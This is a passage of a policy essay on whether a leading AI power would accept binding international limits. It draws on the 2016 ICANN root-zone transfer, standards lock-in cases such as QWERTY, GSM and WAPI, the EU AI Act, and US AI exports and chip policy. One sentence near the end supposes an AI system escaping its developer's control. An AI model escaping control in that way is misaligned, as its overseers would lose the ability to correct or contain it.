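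That left open who would supervise ICANN. CircleID quotes Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, warning that ICANN wanted autonomy "like all organizations" and that others would have to keep it in check. The eventual solution was the Empowered Community, an association through which ICANN's constituent groups can act against its board. If talks fail, the Community can reject ICANN's budgets and ordinary changes to its bylaws, remove one director or all of them, and start an independent review whose result binds ICANN. Changing the most important bylaws requires approval from both the Community and three-quarters of the board.

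The Community is an association under California law, and it can go to California's courts to enforce its power to appoint and remove directors. Moving ICANN to Geneva, as some foreign critics wanted, could have weakened the protections that replaced American supervision.

Governments got more limited powers. When their advisory committee gives formal advice, ICANN's board must look for an acceptable solution, and it needs 60 per cent of its votes to reject the advice. But advice counts as formal only if no government objects, so any member, including the United States, can block it alone. The committee also has no say when the Community decides whether to challenge a board decision that followed the committee's advice. ICANN's rules now included Washington's refusal to accept a government-led successor.

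### Opposition in Congress and the courts

Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans argued that the transfer would help authoritarian governments censor the internet. NTIA's head, Lawrence Strickling, replied in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom* that the contract could not prevent censorship because it covered only technical work. He was right that China could block websites at home without touching the root file. The critics had a better argument that the transfer would remove what the Congressional Research Service calls the "backstop", the reassurance that Washington could step in if ICANN went bankrupt or fell under the control of a single group.

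In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have given Congress 30 legislative days to review the plan, but it never became law. Congress had more effect through the budget. From December 2014 it barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role, and in August 2015, with the plan still unfinished, NTIA extended the contract by a year. The spending ban covered only fiscal years 2015 and 2016, so it expired at midnight on 30 September 2016, at the same time as the contract. Cruz had tried and failed to renew the ban in that month's stopgap spending bill.

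Some opponents also claimed that the root file was government property, which the Constitution allows only Congress to give away. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in September 2016 that the file probably wasn't government property. The attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas went to court with a similar claim two days before the contract ended. A federal judge in Galveston, Texas, rejected their request on the contract's final afternoon, according to Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector*.

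The Obama administration could give up its oversight of the root zone without a vote in Congress because it only had to let a contract lapse. Taking it back would be harder, since ICANN would have to sign a new contract or Congress would have to pass a law, but no treaty or statute forbids the United States from trying.

### Whether this was binding

The United States gave up two powers and kept a good deal else.

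| Power | Position after October 2016 |
|---|---|
| Approving changes to the root file | Given up |
| Choosing who performs the IANA functions | Given up |
| Editing and distributing the file | Verisign, a Virginia company, still does this, now under contract to ICANN |
| Legal authority over ICANN | Kept: ICANN and its affiliate are California corporations |
| The .gov and .mil domains | Kept: ICANN agreed not to reassign them without NTIA's written approval |
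| Prices of .com names | Kept: a Commerce Department agreement with Verisign limits them |
| Root servers | Kept: the government runs three of the thirteen |

American law has continued to matter since the transfer. In 2020 a private equity firm wanted to buy the company that runs .org, the domain that many charities use. California's attorney general, who supervises non-profit organisations in the state, urged ICANN to block the sale. ICANN did so about two weeks later, though many charities had also objected. In an earlier case, victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran asked an American court to let them seize its .ir domain. An appeals court refused in August 2016, partly because a seizure would have harmed other people who used the domain, but American judges had still made the decision.

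Verisign's role also bothers some foreign observers. *Control is Dead Long Live Control* (2022), from the Russian institute PIR Center, notes complaints that Verisign's procedures for maintaining the root file are much less transparent than those for changing the root's security key.

The transfer comes closer to Ikenberry's account of lock-in than to institutional binding. Washington used its position, while it still had one, to choose a successor it liked. This was hardly binding, because the transfer mostly removed an American power without putting the United States under new rules. Its terms restrict other governments at least as much as the United States, since they rule out the ITU.

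Washington also gave up a power that it could hardly have used. The root file has authority only because the people who run resolvers and root servers choose to rely on it. Jon Postel, the engineer who then managed the IANA functions, demonstrated this in January 1998 when he asked root server operators to take the file from his computer instead of the government's contractor. Eight of the twelve he needed did so. The Clinton administration made him reverse the change within days, but no technical obstacle had prevented it. If Washington had deleted .ru, Russian networks would have switched to another copy of the file, and other countries would have started preparing their own.

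Control of the root was valuable only while others trusted it, so Washington lost little by giving up the right to interfere, and doing so made the system less likely to split. The case is a limited guide to AI because a state with much better AI than its rivals could use it for research, cyberattacks or weapons whether or not anyone trusted it. The closest parallel would be an AI service that other countries depended on but could replace. A leader might well accept outside supervision of that service to keep its customers, but still refuse it for the systems its military uses.

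### Tests of the transfer since 2016

In June 2018, under the first Trump administration, NTIA asked the public whether the transfer should "be unwound". This was one of many questions about internet policy in its Federal Register notice, *International internet Policy Priorities* (2018), and the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, reported that Cruz had forced NTIA to include it. No reversal followed. That October, NTIA's head recommended that ICANN make departing senior staff wait before taking jobs that might create a conflict of interest (*Letter to ICANN Board Chair Chalaby on post-employment restrictions*). In 2012 NTIA had been able to make its concerns about conflicts of interest a condition of the contract, but by 2018 it could only make recommendations.

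The request that drew most attention came from Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion. He asked ICANN to impose sanctions by revoking .ru and Russia's other domains, arranging for the cancellation of their websites' security certificates, and shutting down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby (2022), refused two days later. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes his explanation that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority".

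ICANN's refusal to cut Russia off is weak evidence that it could resist Washington, because Washington does not seem to have wanted Russia cut off either. In April 2022 the US Treasury exempted internet communications from many of its sanctions on Russia. But the episode suggests that the transfer spared Washington a hard choice. Under the old system, Fedorov could have asked NTIA to act, and other governments would have treated its answer as American policy. NTIA would have had to either prove the critics of American control right by agreeing or turn down a country that the United States was arming.

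Governments returned to the argument in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly finished a review of the Tunis agreements. According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, Russia and some developing countries were unhappy that private bodies ran the internet's daily operations and wanted a separate track for governments inside the Internet Governance Forum. Supporters of the existing system refused. The final text makes the forum permanent and invites it to arrange a dialogue among governments, with everyone else taking part.

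The United States itself nearly prevented this outcome. It objected to references to gender, climate and the UN's development goals, and signalled that it would probably call for a vote. American technology organisations then wrote to the State Department in support of the forum and the multistakeholder model. On 17 December the United States listed its reservations but let the text pass by consensus. The organisations' intervention is a fair example of how groups that benefit from an arrangement can help keep their government in it, though it is hard to know how much their letter mattered.

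The second Trump administration appears not to have tried to take back the root zone. Stephen Miller, now one of Trump's senior advisers, opposed the transfer in 2016, warning that for internet freedom "there will be no way to make it great again once it is lost". Broadband Breakfast's *Roth Says U.S. Must Lead Global Network Standards to Protect Speech* (2026) reports that NTIA's current head, Arielle Roth, promised in February 2026 to resist more centralised authority over the internet through international institutions. Her position is close to the condition the Obama administration set in 2014, which suggests that even the officials least likely to admire the transfer still want much of what it protects.

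A harder test may come from the root servers. NASA operates one of the thirteen and the US military operates two. In February 2026 Brad Verd sent ICANN a plan for governing the servers (*Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*). The plan would create a council that could revoke an operator's status. CircleID's opinion article *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* predicts that this will put ICANN on course for conflict with the Trump administration.

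The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers, objected in October for almost the opposite reason. It thinks the council could not hold the operators to account, according to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*. The operators would have 12 of the council's 24 votes. ICANN's board was still considering the plan that month. If the board adopts it, a private body in California will claim authority over equipment that the American military runs. That would come much closer to binding Washington than anything it accepted in 2016.

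## Early technical standards and who they bind

The internet's root file has authority because network operators choose to rely on the same copy, and most technical standards last for a similar reason. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) explains that nobody has to follow a standard unless a government writes it into law. Companies usually follow it anyway because their customers and suppliers do. A state whose companies set a standard early can therefore keep an advantage for years without a treaty or a threat. This makes standards attractive to a state that expects to lead in AI, but much less useful to anyone who wants to restrain that state.

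### How an early lead grows

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. Changing the gauge later means rebuilding the track, and this switching cost discourages railways from doing so. Even before anyone lays track, a railway company will avoid a gauge that it expects its neighbours to drop.

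In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) showed how a market can settle on one technology by chance when each purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses once.

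Suppose, with invented numbers, that each buyer values their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 7.5, plus 1 for every earlier buyer of that technology. At first, everyone chooses their favourite. But if the first three buyers happen to prefer A, a fourth who prefers B would get 10 from B and 10.5 from A, so they choose A. Everyone after that also chooses A. The same happens with B if it gets three buyers ahead.

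With no head start, each technology has an even chance of winning, and it takes nine buyers on average to decide the market. If a government buys two units of A before anyone else arrives, A's chance of winning rises to five in six. Reversing the result soon becomes expensive. When A first gets three ahead, a subsidy slightly above 0.5 would persuade the next buyer who prefers B to buy B, but a hundred buyers later the subsidy would have to exceed 100.5. Arthur concluded that small subsidies would not revive the losing technology, while large ones might drive out the winner.

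The buyers in Arthur's model cannot wait or look ahead, and nobody owns either technology. Arthur thought expectations would probably make the outcome more extreme, because a belief that one technology will win can come true even if buyers had little reason to hold it. But two technologies can share a market if the benefit from extra users eventually levels off. This may be common in software, where a program can often translate easily between two formats.

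The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in the 1870s to stop his typewriter from jamming. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the layout stayed in use long after the jamming problem disappeared because typists had trained on it and employers had bought machines that used it, even though August Dvorak had patented a better layout in the 1930s. Arthur cites a report that Dvorak's layout was 35 per cent faster.

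In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this, arguing that the main evidence for Dvorak's layout, a 1944 US Navy study, was badly designed and that Dvorak may have been involved in it. A 1956 government study found no advantage in retraining typists. A sceptical essay on FindLaw argues that lock-in should mean keeping something inferior when people know of a better alternative and could switch without great cost.

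The sceptics probably have the stronger argument about typing. But they are asking whether society lost anything by keeping QWERTY, and a leader that wants lock-in only needs its standard to be hard to replace. The dispute suggests that a much better rival is more likely to displace a standard than a slightly better one. AI is changing so quickly that much better rivals may appear fairly often.

### Who gets to write the standard

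Büthe and Mattli estimate that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produce about 80 per cent of international product standards. Both are private bodies in Geneva, and each country has one vote on a final draft. Their standards matter more because WTO rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where possible.

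Technical committees settle the scope of a standard in the early drafts and rarely return to it. An objection counts only if a member gives technical reasons for it. A country's companies therefore need to hear about a proposal early. They also need to agree on what they want, because a national delegation that contradicts itself is easy to ignore.

European countries usually have one national standards body each, which passes news to companies and reconciles their views. Two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, can then agree a European position. The United States has several hundred standards organisations. Many of them earn money by selling their own standards, so they compete with each other and share information only with their members.

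Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK, and received 1,385 responses. Of the European firms, 93 per cent thought standards should be developed mainly at the international level, compared with 52 per cent of American firms. American firms also reported more often that the first draft of an international standard differed from what they already did. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their research for The Regulatory Review, describes the opposite pattern in accounting, where American institutions are better organised and American interests tend to prevail.

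The survey dates from 2001 and 2002, before China had much influence in these bodies, and it records companies' opinions. Still, it is good evidence that the most powerful state doesn't automatically get the standards it wants from a committee. If a state has dominant companies, they can also set a standard by winning the market before the committee acts, as Microsoft did with Windows.

### GSM and WAPI

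In the early 1980s, Western Europe had several incompatible mobile phone networks, so a phone from one country often didn't work in another. In 1982, European telecommunications authorities began work on a common digital system, later called GSM. In September 1987, operators from 13 countries agreed to build it, and a European directive required governments to reserve the same radio frequencies. The first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991. The United States let its operators choose among competing digital systems.

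By the mid-2000s, GSM networks served roughly four-fifths of the world's mobile customers. InformationWeek credits the standard with helping Ericsson and Nokia become global companies. But the advantage did not last. The next generation of networks used a radio technique developed by the American company Qualcomm, which collected royalties on it. Nokia lost its lead in phones to Apple and Android phone makers, and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

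European governments gave up the option of favouring national systems when they adopted GSM. They had little reason to regret this later, because a network that worked across the continent was worth more to all of them.

China tried to introduce a standard when a rival was already widespread. In 2003 it announced that it would require all wireless networking equipment sold in the country to use a Chinese security system called WAPI. Tech Monitor notes that WAPI was incompatible with 802.11i, the security standard that the engineers' association IEEE developed for Wi-Fi. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese partners to get the technology. Intel and others objected, and in 2004 Washington persuaded Beijing to postpone the requirement indefinitely. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006), Chinese companies stood to gain a head start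 and the chance to license the technology abroad.

Beijing then asked ISO to adopt WAPI, and members voted on it alongside 802.11i. According to InformationWeek, 86 per cent supported 802.11i in March 2006, and 22 per cent supported WAPI. Some members complained that China had developed WAPI in a fairly closed process and had not disclosed its encryption. That June, China walked out of an ISO meeting in the Czech Republic called to hear its appeal, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

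China published the encryption method before submitting WAPI again in 2009. The proposal won a majority in January 2010 despite American and British opposition, but by then the vote hardly mattered. The Linux kernel wireless wiki found little evidence that anyone used WAPI, except sometimes in China. Chinese regulators got it into phones, including the iPhone, by refusing to approve Wi-Fi models without it, but most networks kept using ordinary Wi-Fi security.

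China's unified position and enormous market were not enough to establish its WAPI standard. Wi-Fi was already built into laptops around the world, including those of the Chinese company Lenovo, which publicly supported WAPI. GSM was both earlier and more open than WAPI, so comparing the two cases cannot show which advantage mattered more.

### The AI Act and the trouble with going first

The European Union tried to set legal rules for AI before anyone else. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes how legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The law was published in July 2024 and will take full effect in 2028.

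The EU AI Act describes in general terms what a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must achieve. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing "harmonised standards" with the technical details. Once the EU has formally listed such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Without the standards, a company may not know from the Act alone which tests would satisfy a regulator.

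Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 27 July an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the official reasons were late harmonised standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so another delay in the standards would not automatically postpone the rules again.

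The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only gave itself more time. The delay was due partly to concern about European competitiveness, not only to late standards.

The rules on general-purpose models kept their timetable, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Legislators wrote those rules after seeing more of the technology, and providers can rely on a code of practice until the standards are finished. This suggests that a government can decide early which harms to prevent and who is responsible, but may have to wait to specify how to measure compliance. That delay would be a bigger problem for an early agreement among states. The EU could amend its own law in months, but a treaty might stay vague until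 the leader was strong enough to interpret it as it liked.

### AI standards in late 2026

Several organisations are writing standards for AI, but most of the results are voluntary.

| Organisation | Latest stage | Who has to follow the result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | A joint committee dates from 2017. In December 2023 it published ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations should manage AI. | Companies that want a certificate |
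| ITU | It issues voluntary recommendations. By 2019 Chinese companies had proposed several on facial recognition. | Nobody, unless a government adopts them |
| CEN and CENELEC | They missed an April 2025 deadline. That October they shortened their procedures, aiming to finish the main standards by late 2026. | Sellers of high-risk systems in the EU that want the legal presumption |
| NIST, the US standards agency | It began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, covering security and identity. | Nobody yet |
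| Chinese government bodies | In 2024 they set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. A compulsory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. | For labelling, companies that offer AI services in China |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best known of the early technical standards, and its limits are typical. An auditor can certify that a company has a process for assessing risks, but the standard does not restrict how capable the company's models may be or what a government may do with them.

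Companies have written standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, faster than the committees have. In November 2024 the American company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting a model to outside tools and data. Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Google had already given the Linux Foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies work together.

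Giving a protocol away looks a little like strategic restraint. Anthropic gave up the power to change the format in ways that hurt its rivals, which gave them less reason to build their own. The US government made a similar exchange when it gave up its role in the root zone. In both cases the owner kept what mattered more to it. Anthropic, for example, still controls its models and who can use them.

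Washington's largest effort to spread American AI abroad is an export programme that President Trump ordered in July 2025. The head of the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that runs it, expressed hope that global AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values". Groups of companies apply to have the government promote their products to foreign buyers as a package. The agency's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover hardware, data, models, security and applications. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally be American, and companies from countries of concern, such as China, cannot join. In exceptional cases a foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or provide the models, but only for its own country.

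The programme received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From 30 November, companies can also apply for support on a single deal without offering the whole package. According to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 19 companies lead the 33 groups, and selection does not come with an export contract.

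It is too early to say whether foreign governments will buy the packages. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* reports that many worry about depending on a purely American system, because Washington could threaten to switch it off during a dispute. China appeals to developing countries by working with them on digital governance at the UN and by offering open models, which buyers can run on their own computers. They don't need China's permission to keep using a model they already have, though they may still depend on a foreign supplier for chips.

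### Interface standards and rules of restraint

GSM, Wi-Fi and the Model Context Protocol are interface standards, which specify how one system connects to another. Anyone who wants to connect has to adapt to the design, so if the leader's companies created it, their rivals and users do most of the adapting. A rule of restraint, by contrast, limits what a state may do with power it already has, such as using AI to sabotage another country's electricity grid. The leader has to adapt most to such a rule, because it has the most power to misuse.

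The two also differ in how much they depend on enforcement. A European operator that abandoned GSM would have cut its customers off from networks abroad, so it had good reason to stay even without enforcement. A leader gains by breaking a rule of restraint, as the rising leader did in the earlier numerical example, so the rule holds it only if leaving also brings a loss that outweighs the gain.

A state that works hard to spread its interface standards has therefore shown only that it wants others to adapt to its technology. The American export programme imposes conditions on suppliers and makes buyers more dependent on American products, but Washington promises very little in return. Under the call for proposals, even a chosen package is not guaranteed an export licence. On the day the Commerce Department named the 33 groups, the press reported a new American rule on advanced chips. *美国推动全栈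 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the rule tightened controls on overseas data centres and extended licensing requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule may have good security reasons behind it, but it also reminds buyers that Washington can change the terms when it likes.

A successful interface standard can even make the leader less likely to restrain itself. In the example based on Arthur's model, a buyer who preferred B would eventually lose 100.5 by choosing it. Customers in that position can't easily punish the leader by leaving, so it loses less by abandoning a rule they want it to keep. This risk is smaller if the standard is open, because customers can then change supplier without replacing everything connected to it. A leader that still wants new customers also has some reason to treat its existing ones well.

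The EU's AI Act restrains companies, including American and Chinese ones that sell in Europe. But it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses of AI that weaker states have most reason to fear from a leader.

### When a test could bind the leader

A standard for testing or verification could work as both an interface standard and a rule of restraint. For example, if governments agreed on one test of whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, companies could test a model once and sell it in many countries. If the governments also agreed not to use models that failed, the test would restrain the governments as well.

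Nuclear inspections show how easily a leader can accept the same checks as other countries but little of the restraint. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections under the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty would burden their nuclear industries but not the American one. In 1967, President Johnson offered to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect American nuclear facilities too, except those with direct significance for national security. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. Inspectors could use the same methods in all three countries, but they could not stop the United States from making nuclear weapons. An AI leader could make a similar offer by submitting its companies' products to international tests while exempting its military systems.

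To bind the leader, a test would have to cover the systems its armed forces and intelligence agencies use. People outside the leader's control would have to run the test or be able to check the results, and failure would have to carry a consequence the leader could not waive. Few leaders would accept these conditions just to help their companies sell software. They might accept them to get the same information about a rival, much as the United States accepted binding WTO rulings partly because it wanted other countries to obey them.

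Who receives the information from a chip may matter more than the technology that collects it. In 2025 members of Congress proposed requiring exported AI chips to include location verification, to help the US government find smuggled ones. Similar hardware might one day let foreign inspectors check how much computing power an American data centre was using, if the chips in American data centres had it too and the inspectors could trust the readings. A government could still fill a secret data centre with chips that lacked the hardware, so inspectors would also need to count chips as they left the factory. Counting them is more practical while only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

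## Whether a prospective AI leader has the motive

By December 2026 the United States had the best AI systems, and China was the only other state with a realistic chance of leading. Neither had signed a binding agreement that limited what it could do with AI against other states. If Ikenberry is right, a leader should want such limits when it expects its lead to fade and still needs things from others that it can't easily take. The United States fit only part of that description, because its officials expected it to stay ahead.

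### How far ahead the United States is

The usual estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models is about seven months. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes this figure from Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI, who compared the models on a score that combines many benchmarks. Seven months is an average since 2023, and the gap has ranged from about four months to fourteen. The comparison leaves out models that companies keep for their own use. Companies can also train for particular benchmarks, which may make a follower look closer than it is.

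The value of a seven-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every year, the leader's models could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the follower's. If it doubles every four months, they could handle tasks about 3.4 times as long. The same lead could therefore become much more valuable if progress speeds up.

American officials estimate a much bigger gap in chips. While defending American export controls on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both estimates could be right, because a company with worse chips can stay close by copying methods that others have found, or by renting American chips in a third country's data centre. On 16 November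 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals.

If computing power decides who leads, these controls should widen the American lead. If copying is enough for China to keep up, the lead may stay at a few months whatever Washington does, and it could disappear once China makes good chips of its own. A government that expected its lead to stall or disappear would be close to Ikenberry's leader at its peak and would have good reason to want lasting rules now, but one that expected its lead to widen would be a rising leader and would gain very little by signing early.

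The Trump administration talks like a rising leader. In *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Timothy Frudd (2026) quotes President Trump as saying "we're leading in AI by a lot" and Bessent as saying the United States "must stay ahead". Neither said when the lead might end. They may privately be less sure, but nothing in their policy suggests they are preparing for decline.

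### What Washington still needs from others

The United States could not build its best AI systems alone. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, adds that Japan supplies equipment and materials, South Korea dominates advanced memory, and Australia provides minerals. Gulf states offer money and cheap energy for data centres.

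The United States also depends on its main rival for strategic minerals. China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard. Beijing had suspended but not lifted its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

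After 1945 the United States needed Western Europe's cooperation badly enough to accept some constraints. Its present needs look similar, but most are for goods that private companies want to sell. ASML earns only 1 per cent of its revenue in Europe and sells its most advanced machines almost entirely to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The company could hardly afford to cut off American customers.

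The United States can also pressure its suppliers. Congress is adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill to further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China. The Dutch and French governments strongly oppose it. If the United States can decide what a Dutch company sells to China, it has less reason to offer the Netherlands a say in how it uses AI.

Its need for China's minerals is harder to satisfy this way, because China can retaliate. That gives Washington a reason to keep a trade truce, and it has done so. The truce expires on 10 January 2027 and does not require either side to limit its use of AI.

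### Attack, legitimacy and accidents

A leader may also accept limits to avoid frightening a rival into attacking first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state close to dominance in AI should expect rivals to sabotage its projects, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. If American officials believed this, they would have a strong motive to reassure China before the American lead grew.

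There is some evidence that the United States wants to reassure China. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two countries' armed forces also held talks in Washington in early November on crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters. But Colby still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The United States seems to want to ease China's fears while keeping the advantage that causes them.

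Other states have done little to balance against the United States. Some have joined a Chinese-led AI organisation, and eight European companies have formed a coalition to reduce their dependence on the United States and China. These precautions are sensible, but they don't yet threaten the American lead enough to make Washington bargain over it.

The argument from legitimacy is that the United States will find it hard to change rules it did not help write. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* makes this argument about the November 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, which the United States did not attend. The other governments adopted a declaration calling for AI that is "human-centered" and serves development. Konstantinos Komaitis, who wrote the article, warns that such norms are hard to change once adopted and that technological dominance is fragile without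 influence over norms.

He is probably right about technical standards, because companies build products around them. But he acknowledges that G20 declarations are non-binding and often aspirational. A later American government could sign a similar text or ignore it, so the United States probably lost little by missing this one.

The risk of accidents gives the United States a better reason to want rules that bind other countries. It can regulate its own companies without anyone's agreement, but if China is about seven months behind, Chinese companies will soon have systems as dangerous as today's American ones. The United States would need China's cooperation to make those systems safer, and China would surely ask for something similar in return.

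Bessent draws a different conclusion from the same fear. He said that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Staying at the frontier may help against hackers, but it would help much less if an AI system escaped its developer's control in China or a military system misread a crisis.

### The case for signing early

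An American official could argue for early rules because the country's lead is uncertain. The United States might win by a wide margin, or it might find in 2030 that Chinese companies had matched its chips. An agreement now would insure it against losing. Other governments also have the most to offer now, while American companies still depend on foreign machines and China is only months from developing equally dangerous AI.

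The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best precedent for this argument. The United States was building a fleet that would probably have overtaken Britain's, but it agreed to equal battleship tonnage with Britain, and Japan accepted three-fifths as much. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some still under construction.

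The United States accepted naval limits in 1922 before it had used its advantage in shipbuilding, so a rising leader can accept limits early. But Congress was unlikely to pay for all the planned ships, which gave Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state who proposed the limits, a motive that American AI officials lack. Private investors are paying for most of the AI race, so a president who agreed to slow it would save taxpayers little and annoy the companies. The naval limits also lasted only until 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave the treaty.

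### Leicht's argument and the winner-takes-all belief

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht uses the same treaty to argue against early institutions. The naval race continued for four years after the First World War, although everyone could see it was wasteful. It stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the Americans had little need for more ships. He thinks people who propose AI treaties, like those who wanted to end the naval race earlier, mistake a lack of political incentives for a design problem.

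He argues that Washington wants almost nothing from other governments on AI regulation, since it could pass its own rules at home. It wants help with manufacturing, export controls and military bases, but it can bargain for these country by country. Verification would also require the United States and China to show outsiders some of their most closely guarded secrets, such as how they train their models. Middle powers can't force either country to do this, and Washington may suspect that any rules these powers propose are an attempt to catch up.

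Timing makes this harder, because governments may begin by negotiating about deepfakes or jobs and realise two years later that AI is mainly a military matter. Ministers then take over from technical officials and reopen the compromises. Leicht says this happened to the EU's AI Act, which nearly failed when AI became politically important. He expects governments to act only after something has gone wrong, and then in a hurry, on one narrow problem at a time. He advises having simple proposals ready for that moment.

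Much of this has held up well. Leicht's essay seems to date from 2025, and American policy since then has consisted largely of the bilateral deal-making he described. His view that most governments did not understand how important AI was, for which he cited their weak response to the American chip tiers of January 2025, has aged less well. By November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents were discussing AI in person, yet there was still no treaty, so its absence now has more to do with incentives, and less with ignorance, than he thought.

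Waiting for a crisis also carries a danger with AI that it did not in the naval case, because no power in 1922 was about to become unbeatable. If AI gives one state a decisive lead, a crisis may come only after that state no longer needs anyone's consent. Leicht accepts that hurried agreements can go badly, citing the Treaty of Versailles, but he offers no way to make a leader bargain once it has nothing to gain.

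The belief that the winner takes all may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters on 20 November, using his administration's term for AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had written in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that AI systems may eventually help build better AI systems, so a temporary lead could become a lasting one.

This belief does not by itself rule out a bargain. Suppose the rising leader begins with 0.6 of the power, as in the earlier invented example, but in the second period the winner will have everything and the loser nothing. If both sides think the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the leader needs a fixed share of at least 0.64, and its rival will concede up to 0.69. They can therefore agree on a share in that range, and a cautious government would be especially glad to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing.

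The bargain can fail when the two sides disagree about the odds. If the rival thinks its own chance is 50 per cent rather than 20, it will concede the leader no more than about 0.55, and the leader will refuse. With lower stakes, where the winner got only 0.65 and the loser kept 0.35, the same two governments could just about agree on 0.55. Winner-takes-all beliefs are therefore most damaging when both sides expect to win, as the United States and China roughly seem to.

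The record so far, an average gap of seven months over several years, gives little support to the belief that a lead in AI compounds. Believers can answer that AI has only recently become useful for building AI, and nobody can yet show that they are wrong.

### China's motive

China is behind, so for now it is more like the weaker states in Ikenberry's account, which should want limits on the leader before the gap widens. It needs foreign chips and equipment and has little chance of getting the best of either. It also has its own reasons to fear accidents, since the Communist Party tolerates little that it cannot control.

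Whether a prospective AI leader would accept a limit depends on how the limit would affect its lead. Finke discusses an agreement that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The United States would reach the cap first, and China could then catch up. A rule that fixed each side's present share of computing power would preserve the American lead. China has refused nuclear arms-reduction talks with the United States and Russia for a similar reason, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

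The United States therefore has the least reason to offer the cap that suits China. Finke notes that states' incentives may depend heavily on the size of the gap between them. A larger American lead might make Washington more willing to accept a cap, because the United States could slow down for a while without losing first place. But this would help only if Washington worried more about the risks of AI than about China catching up.

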